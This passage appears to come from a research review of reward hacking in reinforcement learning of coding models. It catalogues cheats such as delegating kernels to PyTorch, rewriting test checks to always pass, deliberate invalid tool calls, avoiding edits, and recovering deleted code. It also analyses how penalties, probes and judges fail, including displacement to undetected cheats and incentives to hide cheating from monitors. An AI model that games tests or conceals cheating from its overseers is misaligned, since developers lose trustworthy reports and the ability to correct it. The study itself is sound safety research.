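Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, argue that such checks miss code that leaves the real work to PyTorch. In their verifier, rules check whether the code actually calls Triton kernels and whether it relies on PyTorch modules. A language-model judge is also instructed to reject kernels that delegate the core computation, copy their input unchanged or omit a necessary step. They gave several models ten attempts at each task and counted the tasks with at least one correct answer, with and without the verifier.

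| Model | Level 1, without verifier | Level 1, with verifier | Level 2, without verifier | Level 2, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL, examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| TritonRL, examples from GPT-OSS 120B | 78% | 76% | 30% | 23% |

Almost all of AutoTriton's apparent success on sequences of operations disappeared. Woo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model without thoroughly checking functionality can teach it such shortcuts. As evidence, they report that AutoTriton's starting model produced valid Triton code on 49 percent of Level 2 tasks, compared with 11 percent for AutoTriton.

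That drop doesn't establish that the marker rule caused displacement, because the worked examples also came between the two measurements. Some of AutoTriton's examples came from PyTorch's own compiler, whose output can contain the same fault. Woo and colleagues give an example from KernelBook, a public collection of such code, in which PyTorch performs the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel. KernelLLM, a model trained on such compiler-generated code by imitation alone, with no rewards or penalties, produced valid code on 3 percent of Level 2 tasks.

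The two versions of TritonRL also suggest that the partial kernels came from the examples the models learned from. On Level 2, the verifier lowered the score of the version that learned from DeepSeek-R1 by 54 percentage points and that of the version that learned from GPT-OSS by 7. Before reinforcement learning, the reductions were already 54 and 12 points. By default, the reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks, so the judge had never penalized partial kernels on the sequences of operations where they were most common.

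These results support Woo and colleagues' criticism of syntax checks, though they don't show what caused the partial kernels. A developer who checked only for the marker would have missed nearly all of the delegation. TritonRL's low rates should be interpreted with some caution, because the verifier used to measure them also supplied its training reward. Code that got past the judge in training would probably get past it again in the evaluation.

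### Checking whether the kernel matters

A company called Makora fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. In their report on that work, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe six hacks:

- The program calls the library and has no custom kernel doing the work.
- The library does the work, and a custom kernel copies the result.
- A custom kernel adds zeros or multiplies by ones.
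- A custom kernel does a real calculation, and the program discards the result.
- The custom kernel sits in a branch that never runs, because the condition guarding it always selects the library.
- The program defines a kernel and never calls it.

Their first defence is reachability analysis. A program parses the answer and collects every name that appears in the class the grader will call. It then looks up the definitions of those names, collects the names in them, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If none of the collected names belongs to a kernel, the reward is zero.

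This check is stronger than looking for a marker, because a kernel that nothing refers to no longer counts. But the analysis follows names without running the program, so a kernel still counts if it sits in a branch that never runs or if it multiplies by one. Makora therefore passes the remaining answers to a second GPT-5, which judges them using a prompt that describes the known hacks. The judge can also answer `unknown_category` for a hack that isn't on the list. This addresses the basic weakness of a list of forbidden actions, but only for new hacks that the judge recognizes as hacks.

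Tehrani and colleagues list the hacks they observed, but not the order in which they appeared or how often. They also don't report which checks were in force when each hack appeared, or how often the judge used the unknown label. Multiplying by one is hard to explain as an attempt to make the program faster, which suggests that the model was satisfying some demand for a kernel. That demand could have come from the reward or from the prompt.

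In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a training environment that records every Triton kernel the program launches. It runs the program in both of PyTorch's modes, one for training a network and one for using it, because they had found an answer that skipped the real computation in one mode and so appeared very fast. If no Triton kernel runs in either mode, the answer counts as incorrect.

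Applied to the hacks above, the three automatic checks give the following results.

| Answer | Marker required | Name reachable | Launch recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch only | caught | caught | caught |
| Kernel defined but never called | passes | caught | caught |
| Kernel in a branch that never runs | passes | passes | caught |
| Kernel that copies its input | passes | passes | passes |
| Kernel whose result the program discards | passes | passes | passes |
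| Kernel for the ReLU, PyTorch for the convolution | passes | passes | passes |

During training with the launch check, the share of Dr. Kernel's Level 2 answers that the check flagged fell from about 20 percent to about 3 percent. On Level 1, it flagged 1.7 percent of the finished model's answers and around 10 percent of AutoTriton's. In a separate run without the check, performance stopped improving after about 50 steps. The check clearly helped, but the flag rates come from the check itself and give no information about the last three rows of the table.

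### Kernels that do almost nothing

Liu, Xu and colleagues describe what they call lazy optimization, in which a genuine kernel ran but did only a trivial part of the job. In one answer, the custom kernel performed a simple sum that took up 0.014 percent of the program's GPU time, and PyTorch did the rest of the work.

Two curves from training with the launch check suggest that trivial kernels were holding the model back. The share of answers that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The curves would look like this if the check had pushed the model from kernels that never ran to kernels that barely mattered, but also if the model had learned the easy part of the job and was stuck on the hard part. Among the kernel-writing records, this one comes closest to showing a new act following a penalty.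 It falls short because the team didn't count trivial kernels over time or compare their number with the run that had no check.

The team did test one rival explanation, that a mismatch between the software generating answers and the software updating the model was making training unstable. Correcting the mismatch steadied the training but didn't raise the ceiling. They then changed the reward. With $T_{\text{custom}}$ for the time spent in the model's own kernels and $T_{\text{total}}$ for all GPU time, a correct answer now earned

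$$R = 1 + \text{speedup} + \frac{T_{\text{custom}}}{T_{\text{total}}}.$$

They also screened answers by the share of running time spent in custom kernels. Training dropped every answer below 30 percent, kept every answer above 40 percent, and kept a growing fraction of those in between. With both changes, the stalled curve rose. In the finished model with 8 billion parameters, 20 percent of Level 2 answers ran at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, up from 5.6 percent before reinforcement learning.

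Even this reward leaves an equivalent action available. Suppose a program calls PyTorch for the whole task, taking one unit of time, and also runs a custom kernel for $w$ units and discards the result, as in one of Makora's six hacks. Its speedup is $1/(1+w)$ and its custom share is $w/(1+w)$. These add up to 1, so the reward is 2 however much time the program wastes. Liu, Xu and colleagues expected the speedup term to discourage inefficient padding, but here the gain in custom share exactly offsets the loss in speedup. Once $w$ reaches about 0.67, the custom share is 40 percent and the screening always keeps the answer. A genuine kernel that did all the work at half PyTorch's speed would earn 2.5, so cheating would earn more only where the model couldn't write such a kernel. The team reports no answers of this kind.

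Researchers also disagree about what counts as cheating. Liu, Xu and colleagues present one answer as a good example of fusion because its custom kernels take 86 percent of the GPU time. The answer leaves a convolution to the library, whose version specialists have tuned so well that a small model has little chance of beating it. Kevin's final rule would give this answer zero, and TritonRL's judge has instructions to call it cheating, though an experienced engineer might have written it.

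The results depend heavily on what counts as a kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues counted kernels that never ran as failures and found that 30.6 percent of AutoTriton's Level 2 answers were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Using their own verifier, Woo and colleagues found a correct answer on 1 percent of Level 2 tasks in ten attempts. The teams used different hardware and allowed different numbers of revisions, but most of the gap probably comes from what each accepted as a kernel. A partial kernel counts as displacement only if the developer regards its reward as unearned.

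### Broken tool calls

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, partly on live use. It collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and can release a new version about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model avoided bad scores. The developers were penalizing poor results rather than a specific forbidden category, and the reward hacks were the model's ways of escaping that penalty.

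Composer works by calling tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. They fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

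The incentive is clear, but how the model learns to act on it is less obvious, because a discarded example produces no update and so can't reinforce a broken call. Broken calls can still become more likely if training makes valid attempts less likely. Suppose valid attempts at a hard request usually score below the average for all requests. Training lowers their probability, and part of that probability shifts to broken calls. On easy requests, valid attempts score above average, so the share of broken calls shrinks. This would concentrate broken calls on the tasks the model tends to fail, which is the pattern Jackson and colleagues describe, and it wouldn't require the model to plan anything.

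The same gap can arise when a developer screens out flagged cheats instead of penalizing them. It is widest when the algorithm compares scores across different tasks. But under GRPO, the advantages of the remaining attempts average zero, and a discarded action can gain much less.

Jackson and colleagues publish no rates for the period when Cursor discarded broken calls or for the period after the fix. "Deliberately" is their interpretation. Coding agents also make invalid calls by mistake, and they would make more of them on hard tasks anyway, since those tend to be longer and more confusing. Cursor itself treats some bad calls as ordinary errors. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its announcement of a later model, describes how the developers respond when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. They insert a reminder of the available tools at that point in the record, see how it changes the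 model's probabilities, and train the model towards those probabilities without the reminder. This method corrects the call whether it was an error or avoidance, so its success wouldn't show which it was.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to a user's code. Jackson and colleagues report that the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

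In a simplified version of the incentive, a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns -1 and a question earns 0. An edit with probability $p$ of being good earns $2p-1$ on average, so asking is better whenever $p$ is below one half. Asking can be what the user wants when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't penalize questions however rarely the model edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if left alone. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, though they don't describe the change.

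Cursor tracked the percentage of responses with edits, so this record includes a measure of behaviour over time, which most of the kernel cases lack. Cursor also identified a specific gap in the reward, which makes avoidance a plausible explanation. But the account doesn't include a comparison run with the gap closed from the start, and a change in the difficulty or clarity of users' requests could also affect the editing rate.

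A single clarifying question can't show whether an agent is being evasive, because honest and evasive questions can have the same wording. Evasion would even improve some measures of quality. For example, Cursor reports that in a test of an improved Composer 1.5, agents' edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often. A model can raise a figure like that by making better edits or by declining to make doubtful ones.

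### Recovering deleted code

For Composer 2.5, Cursor created many training tasks by having an agent delete features from working software while keeping the rest functional. The model being trained then had to rebuild each feature, and its reward was based on tests for that feature.

The model sometimes found remains of what the agent had deleted. In one case, it found a cache left by a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents and classifies them as reward hacking.

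Neither case shows a penalty pushing the model to another route, since Cursor doesn't report having penalized an easier way of getting the same information. The obstacle was the deletion itself, much as in environments whose developers remove later commits from the repository history. Both cases could also be seen as resourceful engineering. The hidden tests presumably call the function by a particular name with particular inputs, so anyone rebuilding it would need the signature, and a programmer who had lost the source file might search the same cache.

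Cursor reports that the workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model became more capable. It gives two examples and no rates, but if the pattern is general, it weakens the reply to Yudkowsky that training can only strengthen what the agent tries. A weaker model would hardly ever have tried to read a type checker's cache and succeeded.

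## The view that a good detector makes penalties work

The kernel-writing records don't show what the model would have done without the penalty. Several research teams have made that comparison by training the same model on the same tasks with and without a penalty. In some of their runs, cheating fell almost to nothing and honest performance stayed the same or improved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which tested such methods on coding and medical questions, concludes that they are a workable way to control reward hacking, though imperfect detectors and differences between training runs remain a problem. On this view, displacement happens because the detector misses some cheats. If it catches nearly all of them and the penalty is large enough, solving the task earns the most reward.

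### A model that can replace its own tests

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model could use the loophole described earlier by writing its own version of the grader's `run_tests()` function, whose name the prompt mentions in passing. An answer counts as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones.

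Nobody told the model about the loophole or showed it examples of cheating. Before training, it used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09 percent of answers. After 200 training steps with no intervention, it hacked in about 79 percent of answers on new problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem and replaced the tests anyway.

In a first round of experiments, the team trained each version of the model three times. They started with a perfect detector, which they could build because they had the real tests. A penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for passing, brought hacking to about zero, and screening brought it to 0.9 percent. Both versions also solved more new problems without hacking than a model trained with the loophole closed. This surprised the team, and they couldn't fully explain it.

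A developer with a perfect detector wouldn't need a penalty, since the real tests could supply the reward, so the results with weaker detectors are more useful. One of these detectors was a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. The probe classified only about 80 percent of answers correctly during training, yet all three runs with a probe penalty ended with no hacking. The worst run contained three hacks in roughly 51,000 attempts.

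Another detector, a language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5), caught between 85 and 95 percent of hacks but raised so many false alarms that it was right only about half the time. The judge's penalty still kept hacking down, but it also greatly reduced honest performance, because GRPO gives each answer a single score. When the judge wrongly flags a good answer, training makes everything in that answer less likely, including the parts that solved the problem. Across all the penalty runs, models trained against more accurate detectors solved more problems honestly.

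### The run that failed with a 90 percent detector

The team also simulated weaker detectors, including the 90 percent detector from the opening section. With that detector, one of the three runs ended up hacking, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15 percent.

Training went wrong because hacks earned more on average than honest failures. A hack earned 3.5 if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it, which gives the average of 0.80 reported earlier. An honest failure earned 0.5. Around step 50, a few hacks escaped detection, which raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all answers, so training reinforced hacking. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of attempts. With that many hacks, luck had little effect on their average reward, which settled near 0.80.

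A penalty of 4.0 would have changed the sign:

$$0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 3.5 = -0.10.$$

The comparison with 0.5 makes the honest failure look slightly better than it is, because this detector also flags one honest answer in ten. The table includes those false alarms.

| Average reward | Penalty 3.0 | Penalty 3.5 | Penalty 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.80 | 0.35 | -0.10 |
| Honest failure | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
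| Correct solution | 3.20 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| Correct solution when wrongly flagged | 0.50 | 0.00 | -0.50 |

A penalty of 3.5 would satisfy the simple condition $P > G/d$, which requires 3.33 here, but hacking would still score higher on average than failing because false alarms raise the threshold to 3.75. A penalty of 4.0 is above that threshold, but the last row shows that a correct solution the detector wrongly flags then scores one point below an unflagged failure, so training pushes the model away from code that works.

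An honest attempt still earned about 1.25 on average under the original penalty, more than a hack earned. This didn't prevent the run from failing, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and on a problem the model can't solve, a hack is compared only with failed attempts.

The failed run also shows how little one can conclude from three runs. With a 70 percent detector and the same penalty, a hack would have earned an average reward of 1.40, so hacking should have been even more attractive, yet none of the three runs with that detector ended above 20 percent hacking. The model hacked so rarely at the start that a run could go well simply because the detector missed few early hacks.

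### Penalizing a hack or dropping it

Screening failed more often than a penalty, even though it looks safer because it never pushes the model away from an answer. In the first round, it reduced honest performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did at the same detector accuracy. But across all detectors, four screening runs ended above 20 percent hacking, compared with one penalty run. With the judge, two of three screening runs ended in hacking.

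In a second round of ten runs, each 400 steps long, Wong and colleagues found that hacking emerged in four, even though a perfect detector dropped every hack from the update and the model never received any reward for one. This happened because an answer that replaces the tests and also solves the problem doesn't count as a hack, so it stays in the update and earns full reward. Training then reinforces the habit of replacing the tests. When the model meets a problem it can't solve, it replaces the tests there too, and nothing in the update discourages it.

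Unlike screening, a penalty makes the model lose reward when it replaces the tests and its solution is wrong. The model still gains from replacing the tests when its solution is right, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Flagging every answer that replaces the tests is a better remedy for either method, so the team later paired screening with a detector that had a low threshold for flagging.

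Screening can also fail when the probe flags too many attempts. In one first-round run, it came to flag more than half of them. The few that remained had most of the influence on each update, so a handful of undetected hacks was enough to dominate training.

### Ten runs and less familiar detectors

The second round also made detection harder and more realistic. In the first round, the team trained the probe on hacks from the same kind of problem. In the second, they trained it on unrelated examples of deception and flattery, and gave a larger judge, Qwen3 235B, a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Most runs with either penalty ended in hacking. The models trained against the judge were only slightly better at honest programming than before training, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse.

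These results look like strong evidence against penalties, but the penalty was probably too small for detectors this weak. In tests before training, the probe caught 51 percent of hacks and flagged 10 percent of other answers. The judge caught 67 percent and flagged 3.5 percent. Using those rates, the penalty of 3.0 and the 35 percent solve rate from before, the average rewards come to:

| Detector | Hack | Honest attempt |
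|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 1.48 | 1.45 |

From the start, hacking brought more reward than not hacking under the probe, and nearly the same reward under the judge. Neither detector would have reliably deterred hacking, even if its accuracy had stayed the same.

The more serious objection is that the judge became less accurate. Its accuracy fell by 43 percent in three of the runs trained against it. Three other judges that weren't used in the training also became 30 to 34 percent less accurate on those runs' answers. The share of hacks followed by a written explanation rose from 5 percent in unmonitored runs to 29 percent in monitored ones, and the share that printed neatly labelled test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. The judge was slightly less accurate on answers with either feature, although it had been instructed not to trust explanations. The individual correlations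 are tiny, so these changes accompanied the judge's decline but don't account for most of it.

The order of events with the probe gives some support to the case for better detectors. The model first took up hacks that the probe would have missed. Its internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score only after hacking had become common. A probe with fewer gaps at the start might have kept the model from taking up those first hacks. The team tested this by training a probe on hacks from three of their unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, hacking never became common and the model's internal activity didn't shift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the shift appeared. Few developers could afford to train a large model once just to build the detector for training it again.

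Halving and doubling the penalty led to different failures. At half the usual size, the penalties were too light and infrequent to matter, so the model learned to hack without needing to evade the probe. At double the size, with the penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed. The probe had also been flagging honest answers, and the model settled on code that made no attempt at the problem, such as a function that returned its own input. This code escaped the penalty and still earned the 0.5 reward for compiling.

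Easier problems helped more consistently. The team replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the share the model could solve at the start from 20 to 49 percent. On this set, 60 percent of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the hard set. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems barely changed this. This is what one would expect if honest solutions compete with hacks for the same reward.

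Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, a lower flagging threshold and a stronger judge in a task outside programming. The model wrote short biographies and could earn reward by inventing details. The ordinary judge penalty had done nothing there, but the redesigned one cut the rate of invented biographies by 86 percentage points. A redesigned probe cut the rate by only 9 points, probably because it caught about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged in training, compared with 68 percent in advance tests.

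### A more accurate detector and a larger penalty

*hacktrace* reports results from a detector that was much better from the start. Its main detector also uses the model's internal activity, but its training labels came from a judge that marked every attempted shortcut, including those that failed to pass the tests. Detectors trained only on successful exploits often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work. This is a serious fault in a detector used for penalties, since a developer wants to discourage the attempt whether or not it works.

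The experiment trained Qwen3-8B to solve competition problems over three turns, with a test file it could edit. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. In one setting with 16 repeated runs, the results after up to 120 steps were as follows.

| Penalty weight | Cheats as share of passes | Honest passes as share of attempts |
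|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a penalty weight of 0.5, a cheat that the detector scores at 1 still keeps half the reward, and the penalty barely reduced cheating. At a weight of 1, such a cheat earns the same as a failure, and cheating declined slowly, reaching zero only after further training. With larger weights, cheating fell quickly, and the share of attempts that passed honestly more than tripled. Hidden tests confirm part of that gain, as 16 to 17 percent of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, up from 3 to 6 percent without a penalty.

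One detector in the same experiment failed. It scored programs by the words they contained, and before training it distinguished cheats from honest code well. By step 240 of training with it as a penalty, at a weight of 10, it usually ranked cheats as less suspicious than honest programs, and cheating was back to 46 percent of passing attempts. The new cheats mostly had no comments, which removed much of what the detector had relied on. The detector based on internal activity, which had no role in that run, still flagged 96 percent of them. Another detector, based on the structure of the code and the values copied from tests, held up for the same 240 steps. High accuracy before training therefore did not guarantee that a detector would keep working, which depended on whether the model could change the features the detector used and still cheat.

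### A penalty that left cheating profitable

The failed run suggests that a penalty must make cheating pay less than failing. *Countdown-Code* provides a counterexample.

In the number game Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, for instance 2, 3 and 4 to make 24. In the coding version, the model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with a function that checks the answer. It returns both files and can change anything in either. The training reward depends on whether the answer passes the returned version of the check. Because the puzzle is simple arithmetic, the researchers can also verify the answer independently.

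Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2 percent of them. Those few examples of cheating were enough that, after reinforcement learning with no intervention, the model cheated on 96 percent of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the check so that it returned `True` for anything.

The researchers then added a penalty $p$:

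$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the check passes and the answer is right} \\ 1-p & \text{if the check passes and the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the check fails} \end{cases}$$

The researchers tried penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Cheating therefore still earned a reward of 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 respectively, while an honest failure earned nothing. Even so, all three penalties brought cheating below 20 percent, larger penalties reduced it more, and the model kept improving at the puzzle.

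The penalty worked because an honest solution earned 1, more than any cheat. For a perfect detector, the deterrence condition that allows for honest success reduces to

$$p > 1-s,$$

where $s$ is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. With a penalty of 0.75, cheating becomes the worse bet once the model can solve a quarter of the puzzles. With 0.25, it has to solve three quarters. That isn't out of reach, since a model trained without the cheating examples eventually solved about 78 percent.

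The group formula also helps penalties work. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a puzzle cheat and one solves it honestly. Without a penalty, all eight earn 1, so the group adds nothing to the update. Any penalty on the cheats gives the honest solution an advantage of +2.65 and each cheat -0.38. A penalty of 0.25 produces the same figures as one of 0.75, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards. A small penalty can therefore have a large effect when a group contains both honest solutions and cheats.

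When every honest attempt at a task fails, training with the same penalty reinforces cheating, because a cheat still earns 0.25 while an honest failure earns nothing. The penalty's success in Countdown-Code depended on a model that could learn to solve most of its tasks, so it is weak evidence that the penalty would work for software repairs that an agent almost never completes.

*Countdown-Code* also compares the penalty with other methods. A strict prompt warning against tampering ended the cheating but also reduced honest solutions to zero. With a milder warning, honest solutions were near 40 percent. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data worked best and required checking the examples only once.

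### Less cheating on tasks the penalty never touched

The researchers also tested the finished models on two ordinary programming benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. Each problem had up to three visible tests, and the rest were hidden. They used a language model to look for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that happened to satisfy them. One such solution compared its input with `[1, 2, 3]` and returned 6.

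| Share of visible passes judged to be cheats | No penalty in training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 14% | 3% |

In training on Countdown, the model was penalized for rewriting the check. On these benchmarks it cheated by special-casing the tests, and it did this much less as the penalty grew. This suggests that penalties don't always just move cheating from one form to another. If they did, a model punished for rewriting checks should have special-cased tests at least as often as before.

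This is good evidence against pure displacement, but it doesn't show that the model learned a general rule against cheating. Reinforcement learning without a penalty had raised the cheating rate on HumanEval from 3 percent to 38 percent, so the penalty may have prevented most of that increase. Even the penalized model cheated about five times as often as the original model. The judge's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human readers. More importantly, displacement needs an alternative that earns reward, and special-casing on these benchmarks never did, because the models never trained on them.

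### The same environment with a detector that misses two cheats

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that could still earn reward through cheats the detector did not cover. They trained Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code using the same fine-tuning data, and restricted the detector to one kind of cheat, replacing the check with one that always passes. The model could also delete the part of the check that requires it to use each number once, or swap the puzzle for an easier one. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the check in 2.0 percent of attempts, deleted the requirement in 1.6 percent and swapped the puzzle in 0.8 percent.

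Without a penalty, the model learned to use the always-passing check in most attempts. The penalty eliminated that cheat, but the model then deleted the number requirement in about 26 percent of attempts. The results were similar for every penalty size tested. A developer with only this detector would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

This is a much clearer case of displacement than any of the kernel-writing records, because Ward and colleagues knew the starting rates and measured the alternative. It also fits the deterrence arithmetic, since this detector never caught a deleted requirement. The alternative was nearly as common as the penalized cheat at the start. The penalty still reduced total cheating, from most attempts to about a quarter.

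Together, the experiment and the benchmark results suggest that any general reluctance to cheat that a penalty teaches is too weak to last when another cheat still earns reward. Ward and colleagues saw the same thing in a very small model that earned a bonus for using certain emphatic words in its answers. When the detector covered all of these words except "indeed", the penalized model used "indeed" consistently.

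The original Countdown-Code result therefore depends heavily on its detector. The formula for the penalty uses the true answer. The researchers point out that a simple comparison of the files would have worked just as well, because in this environment a model can't cheat without changing something it should have left alone. But on the `minutes` task, such a comparison can't distinguish a special case in the source code from any other repair.

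### A list of shortcuts that grows during training

The remaining experiment, from *The Verification Horizon*, used real software. The Qwen Team trained a model to repair bugs from GitHub projects. Even with several routes to the published repair blocked, the model retrieved it in some attempts, and those attempts passed more often than average, as the counts quoted earlier show. Changing the environment couldn't prevent every such search, because some tasks need the network and an agent has to be free to gather information.

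The team responded with a detector that examined the whole attempt, not just the final code. It logged the agent's commands, network requests and version-control operations, the files the agent opened or edited, and the finished repair. It then compared this record with a list of suspicious patterns. The patterns included searching for the original proposal to fix the bug and opening a page that displays the accepted change. Each entry specified the evidence to look for, how the behaviour could leak the answer, and what to do about it. The team penalized attempts that matched a high-risk pattern.

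The list changed as training went on. The update loop worked like this:

1. The model trained for a while under the current list.
2. The team sampled its recent attempts, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the detector.
3. A reviewing agent read these attempts and looked for shortcuts that weren't on the list.
4. Shortcuts that kept recurring went onto the list, and training resumed with the new version.

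The second step can find new shortcuts because it reviews attempts that passed without being flagged. Some of these may be honest, but a successful new shortcut would also be among them. Reviewing only flagged attempts would mostly turn up variations on known shortcuts. Requiring a shortcut to recur presumably keeps one-off oddities off the list, but it also lets the model use a new shortcut several times before the penalty covers it.

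The team tested the result on three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real repair tasks. They called a pass clean if the attempt didn't trigger the detector. The last two columns below combine clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, before → after | Flagged passes, before → after | All passes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
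| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

"Before" means a model trained without the detector, and "after" means one trained with it. On average, flagged passes fell by 28 points and clean passes rose by 20, so about 8 points became failures. The model could evidently complete many of these repairs honestly and had been looking up the answer because that was easier. In the run without the detector, the ordinary pass rate could stay high late in training while the clean rate dropped sharply. Someone who followed only the ordinary pass rate would have preferred the model that looked up answers, because it passed more tests on all three benchmarks.

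These figures are the best evidence that a penalty can work outside a toy problem, but the rates come from the same detector that supplied the penalty. The patterns the team describes mostly involve finding the published repair. Fitting code to the visible tests was far more common in the team's earlier count, at 30 percent of attempts, but the results don't report it separately. If the model had switched from looking up repairs to fitting code to the tests, this table might not show it.

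The Qwen Team doesn't expect the list ever to be complete, partly because nobody can write down everything they want from a piece of software. People often discover a requirement only when they see a program violate it, and a test suite or a list of patterns can cover only the requirements that someone has thought of. Training makes the omissions matter more, because it rewards the model for exploiting any difference between what the detector checks and what people want.

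As with Cursor's models, the model also becomes able to take new shortcuts as it improves, so a list that was once complete no longer covers them all. The team describes a repeating cycle in which a detector guides training well for a time, the model outgrows it, and a better detector allows further progress.

Yudkowsky makes nearly the same observation about patches as the Qwen Team but draws a gloomier conclusion. The Qwen Team treats adding patterns as routine maintenance, like fixing security holes in other software. This is reasonable as long as the reviewer can still recognize a new shortcut and a few weeks of undetected cheating do little lasting damage.

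## The view that penalties teach agents to conceal

The Qwen Team's routine maintenance works only while reviewers can recognize new shortcuts in the record of an attempt. Some researchers think penalties gradually take away this ability, because they give an agent a reason to hide its cheating rather than stop. If they are right, a falling rate of detected hacks can mean that the developer is missing cheating that was previously easy to find and study.

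### Two ways to escape the same penalty

Suppose that on the `minutes` task the agent writes that it can't repair the function and will change the test, then loosens the failing assertion. A detector flags the attempt, which lowers the reward. Training now favours attempts that avoid the flag. The agent could leave the test alone and submit code that fails, or it could loosen the same assertion without writing that it will do so. If the detector relied on that written statement, neither attempt is penalized.

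The formula for training with a charge for drift makes this exact. Let $d(y)$ be the chance that the detector flags attempt $y$. A penalty of $P$ lowers the attempt's average reward to $r(y) - P\,d(y)$, so training leads to

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)-P\,d(y))/\beta}.$$

The penalty multiplies the weight of each attempt by $e^{-P\,d(y)/\beta}$. This factor is 1 for any attempt that the detector never flags, whether it is honest or a well-hidden cheat. With a penalty of 1 and $\beta = 0.25$, the weight of an attempt that the detector always flags falls by a factor of about 55 relative to both.

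An agent can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by hiding that it cheated. But an agent that hides its cheating also passes the tests and gets the reward, while one that honestly tries and fails gets nothing. An honest solution would get the reward too, so concealment, like displacement, is most likely on tasks that the model can't solve.

A hidden hack and an open version of the same hack both pass, so the reward cancels when one divides their probabilities:

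$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hidden})}{\pi^*(\text{open})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{hidden})}{\pi_0(\text{open})}\;e^{P(d_{\text{open}}-d_{\text{hidden}})/\beta}$$

The incentive to conceal therefore depends on the gap between the detection rates for open and hidden hacks, and a detector's overall accuracy is a poor measure of that gap. A detector that catches 60 percent of both open and hidden hacks creates no incentive to conceal. One that catches 95 percent of open hacks and 20 percent of hidden ones does better in most tests, because most hacks start out open. Yet with the same penalty and $\beta$ as before, it multiplies the odds of hiding by 20. Doubling the penalty raises that factor to about 400, and the agent still earns 0.6 on average from a hidden hack.

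Training can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has tried it, but this is less of an obstacle to concealment than to displacement. An agent has to come up with a special case, whereas concealment can be as simple as leaving out a sentence, which language models often do by chance.

### Penalizing actions and penalizing reasoning

A detector that inspects the final files catches a loosened assertion regardless of the agent's written reasoning, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to change that reasoning. To escape this detector, the agent has to change the code, and the changed code must still make the tests pass. This limits how much the agent can hide, because the cheat has to be somewhere in the files. The agent has no such limit on what it can leave out of its written reasoning, since many hacks work just as well when it never mentions them.

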